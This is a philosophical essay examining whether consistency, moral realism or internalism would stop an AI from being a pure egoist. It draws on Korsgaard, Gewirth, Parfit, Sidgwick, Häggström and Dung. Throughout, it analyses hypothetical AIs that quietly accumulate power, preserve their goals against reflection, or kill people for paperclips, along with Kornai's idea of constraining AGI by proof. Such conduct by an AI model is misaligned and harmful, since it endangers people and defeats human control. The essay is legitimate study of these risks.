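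On Korsgaard's reading, Kant regarded humanity as a standing that carries authority. When people treat their ends as good, they claim the authority to make them good, and they have this authority only because they can choose rationally. Anyone else who can choose rationally must have the same authority. Kant called the ideal community of people who legislate in this way the kingdom of ends. Korsgaard compares forcing people to depriving them of a vote, and deceiving them to tampering with their ballots.

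The comparison works well against an agent that claims authority, but an agent can pursue an end without claiming any right to it. A burglar can take the silver without thinking that the owners ought to let him, and can hide from the police without thinking that they wrong him by searching. Korsgaard says that when we choose an end, we expect others not to interfere, but an egoist might expect plenty of interference and plan around it. An AI that demanded legal rights because it was a rational agent would be inconsistent if it denied that people had the same standing. An AI that quietly gathered power could avoid this inconsistency because it would make no claim to rights.

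Korsgaard also points out that people claim authority over themselves. Someone who decides to write a book makes a rule for herself to follow on later mornings, when she may prefer to do something else. An egoist would find this authority harder to do without, since it also has long-term projects. But an egoist can make rules for its own future without supposing that anyone else may make rules for it.

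Even if the argument succeeds, it might give others only limited protection. In a note to *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard says that accepting the laws of morality does not imply that they always override an agent's other commitments.

In *Dialogue*, Erkan tries to repair Korsgaard's account by giving relationships a larger role. Erkan grants that what confers value need not itself be valuable, just as a painter who turns a wall blue need not be blue. But Erkan argues that people act on the same reasons in similar situations, have similar experiences of valuing things, and hold one another responsible, and so come to recognise together the value of each person's choices. Erkan's main concern is paternalism, or overriding people's decisions for their own good, and the account suits that topic because it concerns people who already share a social world.

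Erkan concludes that endorsing one's own reasons is consistent with recognising the same status in everyone else. An egoist that joins in only while it benefits can accept this, because endorsing its own reasons is also consistent with refusing to recognise that status in others.

### Agents and shmagents

Korsgaard's argument is a form of constitutivism, the view that some norms bind every agent because following them is part of being an agent. Anyone who wants to play chess, for example, has to follow its rules, because someone who moves her rook diagonally whenever it suits her is no longer playing chess. Constitutivists hope to find rules of this kind for action itself.

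Korsgaard holds that acting means making oneself into a unified agent, so that one's movements come from the whole person and not from whichever impulse is strongest. In a passage that Erkan quotes, she says that someone who drops an end at the first difficulty never really willed it, and compares this to promising to be faithful to a lover until somebody else catches your eye. This plausibly explains why agents must stick to their ends to some degree, but an egoist can stick to selfish ends as firmly as anyone else.

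Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, raised a more general objection. He imagined a "shmagent", which is much like an agent but lacks the aims or norms essential to agency. If we tell the shmagent that its movements are not really actions unless it aims to constitute itself, it can reply that we may call them what we like. To criticise it, we would have to show that it has a reason to be an agent. The rules of agency cannot provide that reason, just as the rules of chess cannot give someone a reason to play chess instead of another game.

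The usual reply is that nobody can escape agency. A person can give up chess, but deciding to give up agency would itself be an exercise of agency, and anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already weighing reasons. In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) notes that some constitutivists base the authority of their norms on this inescapability, and argues that philosophers have considerably overestimated the force of Enoch's objection. In *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, Paakkunainen (2018) suggests that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if they have no reason to be agents. Similarly, a person can have a reason to feed their body without needing a reason to have one.

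Paakkunainen's reply seems right, within its limits. The fact that we cannot escape being agents is less persuasive by itself, since a prisoner whose guards make him play chess may have no reason to try to win. The larger difficulty is that constitutivists need norms that are both inescapable and concerned with other people. If an agent is anything that has ends and organises its behaviour to achieve them, then perhaps every thinking being must be an agent, but that includes egoists. On a richer definition that also requires treating other people's reasons as one's own, egoists would not be full agents, but they could live quite successfully as shmagents.

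### Would the argument apply to an AI?

Developers might actually build a shmagent, which for people is only a thought experiment. Korsgaard thinks that morality requires the ability to assess the grounds of one's actions, and that other animals lack this ability. An antelope that sees a lion knows to run, she says, without knowing that it has a reason to run. A program that always selects the action with the highest score on a fixed function resembles the antelope in this respect, however good its predictions are. Nothing in its calculation requires it to judge that its goal is worth pursuing. It selects its actions but not its final goal, because its developers wrote the function. The regress argument traces back from a judgement of worth, so it cannot begin with a program that makes none.

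Wright (2023) similarly argues in *Humanity Compatible* that a machine with several competing incentives cannot freely choose which to treat as its reason, and instead always follows those that best satisfy its performance measures.

One might object that a human brain, seen from outside, also just does what its strongest motives cause it to do. Korsgaard answers that when a person deliberates, she seems to herself to be something over and above her desires that chooses which one to act on. If seeing oneself this way is what matters, being a machine does not rule out Kantian agency, but the machine would have to be able to take the same view of its own goals.

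It is harder to say whether language models can do this. They can write out reasons for and against a goal, and their developers do not simply give them a function to maximise when they run. But a system could write out such reasons without being able to change its goals in response to them.

A system that could not reflect in this way would not be a full agent by Korsgaard's standard. It might still predict and plan just as well, so people who stood in its way would be no safer.

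The ability to reflect would not necessarily change what an AI did, either. A reflective paperclip maximiser could claim that paperclips would be worth making even if nobody had ever chosen them. It would then deny that their worth depends on its choice, so it would not have to place any special value on its power to choose. We might find its claim absurd, but Korsgaard could not refute it by showing that it is inconsistent. A reflective egoist could accept that it values its own agency and still refuse to value anyone else's.

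### A Kantian machine

Developers could also try to build respect for humanity into a machine directly. Wright considers a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants machines to pursue our objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are, which would give them an incentive to seek guidance before acting. Russell wants the machines to treat our objectives as preferences over complete future lives, but Wright argues that this would miss something important about how people choose.

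Wright gives the example of a patient who declines a treatment because she fears the pain, although she knows it would be good for her overall. A machine that satisfies preferences might conclude that she really wants the treatment, and force or manipulate her into having it. If it knew that she strongly objected to manipulation, it would at best treat her like a child who refuses her medicine. A Kantian machine would first respect her refusal, then help her overcome her fear. In Wright's view, the preference-satisfying machine treats the patient's rational agency merely as a means, even if it has no self-centred goals, because it gives her consent weight only as a way to promote her overall good.

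The Kantian machine could behave like this without following Korsgaard's argument. Wright thinks that programmers can make a machine do what is right, but cannot make it freely choose to do so because it is right. On this view, the machine would lack autonomy in Kant's sense even while it respected the patient's autonomy.

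## Arguments that consistency rules out pure egoism

Korsgaard's argument does not apply to an agent that never claims its ends are worth pursuing. Other philosophers have tried to show that the egoist is inconsistent using only weaker premises that any egoist seems to accept, such as that it needs to stay free in order to act, or that its own future matters.

### From needing freedom to having a right to it

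The American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that agents contradict themselves unless they respect other agents' freedom and well-being. He reasoned from inside the agent's own point of view, so the steps are in the first person. In outline:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good, at least in the sense that I am motivated to achieve it.
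3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, and others ought not to interfere with them.
6. I have this right because I am an agent, so every agent has it.

The first four steps don't refer to morality, and even Gibbard's coherent Caligula could accept them. In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) compares the third step to Omohundro's and Bostrom's claims that AI systems with very different final goals would share certain instrumental ones. Writers on AI risk usually see an AI's need to survive and stay free as a source of conflict with people, whereas Gewirth thought the same need would lead an agent to recognise rights.

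The standard objection is to the fifth step, because needing something is different from having a right to it. A spy, for example, needs her freedom to complete her mission and will do a great deal to keep it, but she does not have to think that the officers hunting her are doing anything wrong.

Gewirth replied that the spy contradicts herself if she denies that others ought to leave her free. In denying it, she accepts that they may lock her up, and so that she may lose her freedom, but she has already said that she must have it. However, she can believe both without contradiction, because "must" and "may" concern different things here. "I must stay free" is about what her mission requires, while "they may lock me up" means that no rule she recognises forbids it.

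The sixth step is open to Korsgaard's criticism of arguments from consistency. An agent can accept that others have such a right from their own point of view without accepting any duty to them.

### What the computer checked

Kornai quotes the philosopher Kai Nielsen, who was sure that Gewirth's central thesis "just has to be wrong" and thought the task was to find the error. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, made that search easier by translating the argument into formal logic and verifying it with Isabelle, a proof-checking program. An ordinary laptop checks the whole proof in under a second. In their version, an agent has a right to something if it is obligatory that nobody interferes with the agent's having it.

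A checked proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise or argue that the formal sentences misstate what Gewirth meant. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also used a program to find an imaginary world, with just one individual, where all their axioms hold. The axioms therefore do not contradict each other, but they could still be false of real agents.

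To make the proof work, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add premises that Gewirth had not stated. One is that if something ought to be the case, it also ought to be possible. Another is that if something is necessarily good for an agent, and can come about, then it ought to. They call the issues they fixed minor, but in a longer document, *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2026), they explain that they added the premise about goodness to make the argument correct, and that it was the weakest one they could find. This premise leads from "this is necessarily good for me" to "this ought to be", the step that the spy rejected.

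The premise also covers every agent's good and holds from every agent's standpoint, and its "ought" doesn't specify whose standards it expresses. An egoist that accepted the premise would therefore already accept that a stranger's freedom ought to exist, simply because it is necessarily good for the stranger. Extending the right from one agent to all agents is then easy, since the premise already covered them all.

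If we add the labels, the same steps show that nobody should interfere with Ann by Ann's standards, and that nobody should interfere with Bill by Bill's standards. Bill can agree with both statements and still interfere with Ann. So the formal work supports the standard objection more than it supports Gewirth, although Fuenmayor and Benzmüller did not set out to defend or attack his theory.

### Kornai's hope of binding machines by proof

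Kornai, writing before anyone had formalised the argument, hoped that a proof of Gewirth's principle would protect people from artificial general intelligence. He estimated that safety would require no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations. Physicists know most physical constants to only nine or ten digits, so he thought no physical lock could be reliable enough, but mathematics could be. No AI can square the circle with ruler and compass, for example, however intelligent it is and whatever its utility function. Kornai argued that if Gewirth's principle were a theorem too, it would bind every AI able to follow the proof, and for those systems it would "trump" the orthogonality thesis.

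Gewirth's principle differs from a theorem of geometry in an important way, because an AI can act against it. An AI that rejects the theorem about circles still cannot square one, but an AI that rejects Gewirth's principle can still lock people up, and at worst its beliefs are inconsistent. Kornai admits that the pain of contradiction is relatively mild and that people live in contradiction all the time.

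Kornai's solution is that better reasoners would restrain worse ones. He hopes for a further theorem, that any system of logic that can prove more than a certain standard system also proves Gewirth's principle. AIs that respected the principle would then have a competitive advantage. He calls these remarks speculative. It is hard to see why those AIs would have an advantage, since an AI that used labelled oughts could reason just as well about engineering or strategy.

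The AI would also have to recognise people as agents. In Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's logic, this follows from an axiom that being an agent is an essential property, so anyone who is an agent from their own standpoint is an agent from everyone's. A real machine would have to infer this from what it observed. Kornai worries that an AI might place humanity below the threshold for agency, as people do with goldfish. He also mentions that a loose coalition of AIs might deny that it has a single "I" for the argument's first step to refer to.

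Kornai aimed only for a minimal constraint. Even if the whole argument worked, an AI bound by the principle would have to avoid interfering with people's freedom and well-being, but it would not have to work for their benefit.

### From tomorrow's self to other people

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel took a different starting point in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Suppose you will move to Italy next spring. You will have a reason to speak Italian then, and this gives you a reason to study it now, even if you have no desire to. Nagel thought that someone who denied this would fail to see the present as one time among many, all equally real.

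Nagel then made the same argument about people. He thought that someone who recognises only reasons based on their own interests fails to see themselves as one person among many, all equally real. If my headache gives me a reason to get rid of it, that reason should remain when I describe the situation from the outside, as somebody having a headache. Anyone who could help would then have a reason to do so.

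But an egoist can believe that other people are entirely real. It can also describe its reasons impersonally, by saying that each person has a reason to relieve their own headache. This description mentions nobody in particular, and it gives nobody a reason to relieve a stranger's headache. Nagel later moved away from the view that all reasons are shared, and in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) he accepted that some belong to particular people.

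The egoist can also point out that a prudent sacrifice benefits the person who makes it. Someone who spends the winter learning Italian verbs can later order dinner in Rome, whereas someone who gives away an aspirin gets nothing for it. That is true, but it doesn't explain why it should matter so much who gets the benefit if it matters so little when the benefit comes.

### Neutral about when, partial about who

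Parfit pressed this question in *Reasons and Persons*. Suppose an agent can have one unit of pleasure today, have three units next year, or give a stranger five units next year. An egoist takes the three units, an agent that cares only about the present takes the one unit today, and an agent that is neutral between people gives the stranger five.

The egoist thinks that an agent who cares only about the present is making a mistake, because a pleasure is no worse for coming later. A neutral agent, who gives everyone's pleasure equal weight, can criticise the egoist in the same way, because a pleasure is no worse for being somebody else's. The egoist can reply that the other person's pleasure won't be its own, but the agent who cares only about the present can likewise reply that next year's pleasure isn't happening now. The egoist needs its own reply to be good and the other to be bad, and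 it is not obvious what the difference is.

Two positions avoid the inconsistency. Full neutrality holds that neither the time of a benefit nor the person who receives it affects how much it matters. Full relativity holds that an agent's reasons depend on both who it is and when it is choosing, so only its present aims count. Those aims can still include wanting its life to go well for the next century.

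Parfit's argument may not force the egoist to change its position. Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher whose work Parfit was developing, thought the distinction between one individual and another was real and fundamental. Parfit's account of identity as continuity seems to make that distinction less deep. But Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, points out that an egoist could accept this account and still be neutral about time, trying to make the whole connected series of its experiences go as well as possible. According to Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Parfit came to think his argument had some force but was not decisive.

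Developers could in principle build a machine that took either way out, full neutrality or full relativity. A fully neutral machine would have a utility function that gives everyone's welfare the same weight at every time. Designers usually imagine something closer to a fully relative machine, a program that always chooses what its current utility function ranks highest and so acts only on its present aims.

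A selfish machine can also take this second way out. If its current utility function values its own good at all future times, it will behave exactly as the egoist does. It would have no argument to offer an agent that did not care about its own future, but it doesn't need one, because it need not claim that reason requires anyone to be prudent. Parfit's challenge is therefore a much bigger problem for rational egoism, a theory about what everyone has reason to do, than for an agent that just happens to be selfish.

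A machine that cared only about the present would be a poor investment. If it could gain one unit each day but would lose three the next day as a result, it would accept every time. Over ten such choices, it would gain ten units and lose thirty.

For software, it can also be unclear whether a later benefit goes to the same agent or to a different one. If an operator moves a program to a new server overnight and deletes the old copy, a benefit to the program on the new server tomorrow could count as either.

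### A universal rule that is still selfish

Requiring an agent to accept only rules that apply to everyone does not rule out egoism, because the rule that each agent should pursue its own good names nobody and applies equally to all. People often think that it does, and that an egoist must be making an exception for itself. Suppose a mine is flooding, and the lift has room for only one of two miners, Ana and Ben. Under the rule, Ana should take the place, and so should Ben. Ana can accept that Ben should take it and still push him out of the way to take it herself.

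If Ana's rule were instead that everyone should pursue Ana's good, Ben would have to give up his place, and Ana would owe us an explanation of what makes her special. A ban on unexplained exceptions excludes this rule but not universal egoism.

The fact that only one miner can leave doesn't make universal egoism contradictory either. Two tennis players should both try to win, although only one of them can. A player can believe that her opponent ought to aim at her weak backhand and still hope that he doesn't think of it. Similarly, Ana can believe that Ben should fight for the place and choose not to tell him.

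The British philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that egoism contradicts itself. He claimed that something can be "my good" only if it is good, without qualification, that I have it. In that case, everyone has as much reason to bring it about as I do. If Ana says that her survival is good without qualification, she has to explain why Ben should ignore it and why she should ignore his. She can avoid this by saying only that her survival is good *for her*.

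### Sidgwick's tie

In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Sidgwick considered an egoist who claims that his own happiness is good from the point of view of the universe. We can show this egoist that, from that point of view, his happiness is no more important than an equal amount of anybody else's. But if the egoist says only that his own happiness is the ultimate end for him, he has not contradicted himself, and Sidgwick knew of no proof that could change his mind.

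Sidgwick also believed that careful thought would show anyone that one person's good matters no more than another's. So he had two principles that seemed equally rational but conflict whenever an agent can help others only by making itself worse off overall. He called this the dualism of practical reason. A god who made up for every sacrifice would remove the conflict, but Sidgwick did not think he could show that there was one. He concluded that it must be rational to follow either principle, and he despaired of finding a rational basis for deciding what we ought to do.

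Crisp and Parfit have suggested that the despair was unnecessary, because self-interest and the general good might both provide reasons, and what you should do in each case would depend on which reason is stronger. Parfit imagined a shipwreck in which you can save either yourself or a stranger who would live somewhat longer. He thought that the many years of happy life ahead of you would give you enough reason to save yourself, even if saving the stranger would be slightly better overall. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answered that the stranger has even more years at stake, so the reason to save her is stronger from an impartial standpoint.

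Both sides in that dispute disagree with the pure egoist, which would save itself to gain one more day of life even if the stranger could have lived for another fifty years. If reasons of both kinds have weight, the best of these agents is something like the self-favouring one, provided it does not favour itself too much.

### Explaining egoism away

In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) use an evolutionary argument to try to break Sidgwick's tie. Natural selection favours creatures that look after themselves, so people would tend to find it obvious that they should pursue their own interests, whether or not this was true. Impartial concern for strangers usually reduces the number of descendants an individual leaves, so selection does not explain why anyone believes they should have it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer attribute this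 belief to reason, a general ability that helped our ancestors survive but also lets people grasp truths that do not aid survival. On their account, evolution gives us grounds to distrust the intuition in favour of egoism but not the one in favour of benevolence.

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, stresses that an evolutionary explanation of why people believe egoism cannot show that egoism is false. At most, it can show that they have no good grounds for believing it.

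Evolution may not even explain egoism. Crisp observed that selection should produce concern for one's relatives as well as oneself. When asked whether he would die for his brother, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane said no, but that he would for two brothers or eight cousins, who together would carry, on average, as many of his genes as he did. Kahane adds that a thorough egoist would probably have done badly in the small, close communities of our distant ancestors. Evolution might therefore explain why most people reject egoism.

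Singer and de Lazari-Radek grant that natural selection would not favour exactly egoism, but they think egoism is closer to what it favours than benevolence is. Someone who saves his own life can go on to have and protect children, while someone who gives it up for a stranger usually can't.

Crisp also compared egoism with arithmetic. The ability to count was useful to our ancestors, but that doesn't make anyone doubt that 7 + 5 = 12. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that counting helped people survive only because they got the right answers, whereas a belief that one should look after oneself would have helped them whether or not it was true.

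Kahane's main objection is that evolution explains why people think pain is bad at least as well as it explains why they put themselves first, since animals that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants. If this sort of explanation discredits a belief, we have to give up the belief that pain is bad. The principle of benevolence would then be useless, because we would know that everyone's good mattered equally but not what was good for anyone. If we may instead keep the belief that pain is bad because it still seems true on reflection, the egoist may keep egoism for the same reason.

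De Lazari-Radek and Singer had suggested that if evolution can explain why people believe each theory of what is good for them, none of the theories is weakened relative to the others. Kahane replies with the example of a cult whose members disagree about what makes their leader great. When they learn that somebody brainwashed them all into admiring him, they should conclude that they have no reason to think him great, rather than carry on arguing about why he is.

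Andes (2019) argues in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology* that the belief in benevolence is also open to debunking. Singer and de Lazari-Radek call their own argument "persuasive but not decisive", but even that seems too favourable given Kahane's objection.

### Crisp's planets

Crisp, who once defended something like Sidgwick's dualism, now has doubts about egoism for another reason. He imagines visiting two planets. On one, people are willing to waste value for no reason. On the other, people sacrifice their own good for others and attach no importance to which person is which. He finds it easier to doubt the rationality of the first group.

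This is evidence against rational egoism, since the unselfish people do not seem to be making a mistake. It is weaker evidence that egoists are irrational. To test that, we would need a third planet where everybody cared only about themselves, and Crisp does not describe one.

In another of Crisp's examples, two outcomes are alike except that one contains less happiness. He thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is some reason to prefer the happier one. A pure egoist unaffected by either outcome would be indifferent between them. If Crisp is right, the egoist overlooks a reason and so is not fully rational in the demanding sense. But it has not contradicted itself, and if it does not see the reason, pointing to its other beliefs will not persuade it.

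### An agent that did not evolve

If an AI found it self-evident that it should pursue only its own good, natural selection could not directly explain that belief. But de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument can be adapted, because on their view a belief is discredited by any cause that would have produced it whether or not it was true, and evolution is only one such cause. An AI might have absorbed the belief from human writing, in which case evolution would explain it indirectly. Its training might also have accidentally rewarded the belief.

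The argument is unreliable for machines because the same reasoning can be used against benevolence. It depends on the claim that selection explains people's egoism better than it explains their benevolence. But if developers trained an AI to treat everyone's interests equally, the training would explain its belief in benevolence, whether or not that belief was true. If the AI came to favour egoism despite its training, it could claim to have reached egoism by reason. A second AI, trained to be selfish, could use the same argument to support benevolence. Presumably they can't both be right about what there is reason to do.

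De Lazari-Radek and Singer challenge the belief that one ought to pursue one's own good. But an AI could also have its own good as a final goal without holding any belief about whether it ought to, just as a paperclip maximiser need not believe that it ought to make paperclips. Such an AI would have no grounds for its goal, so learning that the goal came from an accident of training would not undermine any.

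## Whether knowing what is right would change what an agent wants

A highly intelligent AI would probably study moral philosophy, if only to predict what people will do. If there are moral truths, it might discover them. Some philosophers have suggested that it would then want to act on them, whatever it had wanted before.

### From moral truth to a moral machine

The argument has three premises:

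1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants (moral realism).
2. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually every kind of thinking, would know these truths.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that an action is morally required is motivated to do it (motivational internalism).

It seems to follow that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2018) treated moral realism as one of four challenges to the usual theory of what AI systems would want, and found none of them conclusive. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) called the combination of premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because philosophers dispute every part of it, and he doubts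 that all the premises are true.

His third premise says that moral knowledge compels a sufficiently intelligent agent to act, which is a stronger claim than ordinary internalism. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) gives the usual definition of internalism, that someone who sincerely judges stealing to be wrong must have at least a minimal motivation not to steal. A thief can have that motivation and steal anyway. Likewise, an AI might be slightly reluctant to kill people but still do it if that produced enough paperclips.

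The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), points out that the premises are reasonably popular. He cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which about 65% of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that moral judgement is necessarily linked to motivation, and 45% towards externalism, which denies this.

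The 65% and 41% figures alone are compatible with anywhere from about 7% to 41% of metaethicists holding both views. Multiplying them gives 27%, but that would be correct only if a philosopher's opinion on one had no bearing on the other, and Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists. This makes sense, because beliefs about facts do not usually motivate anyone by themselves. A philosopher who thinks that moral judgements express attitudes can easily explain why they motivate, but a realist has to explain why moral facts should differ from other facts in this way. Many internalists also accept only weaker versions of the third premise.

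The second premise is uncertain too. Sekatskaya sees only "a decent chance" that people and AI would come to share moral values if realism were true, because we don't know what the true values are or how anyone discovers them. An AI that found them would follow them whether or not its designers approved.

We might not approve of an AI that acted on the true morality. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. Such an AI would then have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested reserving the Milky Way for us and devoting the other galaxies to pleasure. But people could impose this compromise only if they could still choose the AI's goals, which requires the third premise to be false.

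### Being good at ethics without caring about it

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, imagine a superintelligence whose goal is to win at the board game Go. Writers on AI risk assume that it could work out that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also work out that killing everyone is bad, or that its goal needs reconsidering. It seems arbitrary to assume that it could reach the first conclusion but not the others.

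Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals but not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the world's best ethics papers and give the most accurate answers about what it ought to do. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, these answers would not motivate it to do anything else. It could reconsider its goal, but the argument for goal preservation implies that it would normally keep that goal.

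Häggström adds that being able to consider a claim is different from being able to accept it. Greater intelligence makes it harder to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim that killing everyone is bad is also false, provided the killing doesn't change the number of wins. If "bad" instead means "breaks the Ten Commandments", the AI could agree that killing everyone is bad and carry on, because it cares about Go and not about the Commandments.

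This reply works if an agent can only be motivated by what serves the goals it already has. Internalists about moral judgement deny that, so the reply does not refute the third premise. Häggström noticed a similar problem in one of his own answers. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a paperclip maximiser could not realise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that an AI that switched for this reason would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this was somewhat circular, since it assumed that an agent can have a final goal that moral insight cannot change.

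People also seem to change their final goals after thinking about them. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we do not revise. This is not very convincing, since hunger strikers sometimes starve themselves to death for a cause. He argues more convincingly that even if reflection changes what people want, AI systems are very different from people, and training might fix their goals through a process unrelated to their reasoning.

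### The amoralist

Dung answers the third premise directly with the amoralist, a person who understands morality very well in theory but is completely unmoved by it. An example would be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives her friends good advice, yet never feels any motivation to do what she says people ought to do.

Strong internalists usually accept that there could be such a professor, but they deny that she sincerely judges that she ought to do these things. Some say she uses "ought" as if in inverted commas, to mean what other people call obligatory. Others say she has not fully grasped the concept. On either account, she lacks the right connection between her words and her motives, and more intelligence would not give her that connection.

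Strong internalism likewise does not rule out a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the AI's statement was not a sincere moral judgement, which would not make the AI any less dangerous.

Dung's reply shows that the original argument is ambiguous about what it takes to know that killing is wrong. Intelligence plausibly gives an agent the professor's kind of competence, but only sincere judgement, in the internalist's sense, brings motivation. If knowing that killing is wrong requires such a judgement, we can no longer assume that every superintelligence would know it.

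Lacking this knowledge would hardly limit what an AI could do, though one could object that such an AI would not be a superintelligence. Similarly, someone with no sense of humour might learn to predict exactly which jokes will make an audience laugh. The predictions would be just as accurate whether or not we say this person knows what is funny.

### When the unmoved agent is irrational

Weaker versions of internalism say that moral judgements motivate people who meet some condition. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that someone who judges an action to be right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. On this view, a depressed man could sincerely believe that he ought to visit his sick friend and feel no desire to go, but he would be practically irrational.

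An unmoved superintelligence might then be as sincere as the depressed man, so we could not explain its indifference by saying that it never made a moral judgement. Dung replies to such views that a superintelligence might not meet the condition. If the condition is practical rationality, the plausibility of this reply depends on what "rational" means.

A paperclip maximiser can believe that killing is wrong, kill anyway, and still be instrumentally rational. It may well be irrational in the sense that it fails to respond to reasons, but intelligence in Bostrom's sense does not guarantee that kind of rationality.

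Coherence is harder for Dung to dismiss. Many philosophers think it is incoherent to believe that you ought, all things considered, to do something and not intend to do it. A superintelligence would probably avoid most incoherence. If it believed that it ought, all things considered, to spare people, coherence would require it to intend to spare them. If that belief were true and well supported, the superintelligence could not simply drop it, as Jo could drop the plan to kill Jay.

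However, the AI could believe that killing is morally wrong without believing that it ought, all things considered, not to kill, just as a guest may know that etiquette forbids leaving early and see no reason to stay. Smith tried to link the two beliefs by analysing judgements of what is right as beliefs about what we would want if we were fully rational. He expected all fully rational people to want the same things in the same circumstances. Street would deny this, since she thinks that the coherent Caligula makes no mistake. We would therefore have to know that full rationality leads every agent to the same moral desires before we could use Smith's view to conclude that it would make a superintelligence moral.

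### Learning about people and learning to be good

Even if an agent can in principle be intelligent without caring about others, intelligence and concern for others might develop together in practice. Peter Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that learning to respond well to evidence and to the ethically relevant features of a situation may have a common basis. If so, developers could not leave out an AI's ethics without damaging its general ability to solve problems.

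Railton draws on research about children. An infant depends on the people around her, so she needs to predict them, which leads her to form an idea of what they want and believe. Toddlers will try to help a stranger finish a task that has gone wrong, without being asked or rewarded. At three or four, children question an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or harmful. Children also start out trusting people. An infant who waited for proof that others were reliable would miss the experiences she needed to find out whom to trust.

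This is good evidence that understanding other minds helps people to learn. But an agent can represent people's goals in order to predict them without valuing those goals for their own sake. A swindler, for example, needs to know what his victims want. Children may learn to understand other people's goals and to care about them together because of how they grow up, whereas an AI could learn about people from their writing without depending on a parent.

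Railton acknowledges that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful. He distinguishes exploiting a community that shares knowledge from building one, and gives the example of self-driving cars, which would learn faster by pooling their data than by hoarding it. But an egoist could pool its data too, for as long as that benefited it.

### What psychopaths know

Railton also relies on research about psychopathy, a set of traits that includes lack of empathy, lack of guilt and poor impulse control. He cites evidence that psychopaths have serious problems with attention, self-control and anticipating bad outcomes, even for themselves, as well as studies linking psychopathy to lower general mental ability. This evidence contradicts the popular image of the psychopath as brilliant and controlled.

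Larger bodies of evidence give less support to the link with intelligence. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* combined 143 studies and found that neither psychopathy nor the related traits of narcissism and Machiavellianism had any meaningful relation to intelligence. The exception was a small negative correlation for Factor 2 psychopathy, which covers impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour. Coldness towards others belongs mainly to Factor 1. Lower intelligence therefore seems to be associated more with poor self-control than with lack of concern for others, and an AI could lack that concern without being impulsive.

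Psychopaths also seem to understand morality better than many people suppose. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. They found a correlation of 0.14 between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement, so differences in psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation in judgement. The correlation averaged 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, so the overall figure may be too high.

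Some of the tests asked participants whether they would sacrifice one person to save several. Marshall and colleagues counted this willingness as a sign of psychopathic judgement, although it is the right choice according to some moral theories. Other tests asked people to rank reasons, such as those for and against stealing a drug to save one's wife. On these tests the correlation was 0.10. The abstract describes this as statistically significant, but the results section gives a *p*-value of 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

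*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports another experiment, in which 102 students considered ten moral dilemmas. For each, they said whether it was acceptable to do harm for a greater benefit and whether they would do it. Students with stronger psychopathic traits more often said that they would do the harm, but they were no more likely to call it acceptable. This is roughly what we would expect if some people know what is right but care less about it. However, the students were answering questions about imaginary cases, and few of them can have been clinical psychopaths.

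Psychopathy is linked to some differences in moral judgement. *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents* (Young, Koenigs and colleagues, 2012) compared 20 criminal psychopaths with 25 other criminals and found that the psychopaths judged accidental harm more leniently. In *Beyond Trolleyology*, a study of American online workers suggests that people with stronger psychopathic traits differ both in what they find acceptable and in what they think society finds acceptable. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, different components of psychopathy predict opposite moral decisions, which may be why earlier results were mixed.

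So psychopaths are not perfect examples of amoralists, and a strong internalist could say that they answer the questionnaires without making sincere judgements. But this evidence still counts against the idea that people need normal concern for others to be good at moral reasoning. It is weaker evidence about AI, whose abilities and motives may not combine as they do in humans.

### Would a superintelligence see that paperclips are not worth making?

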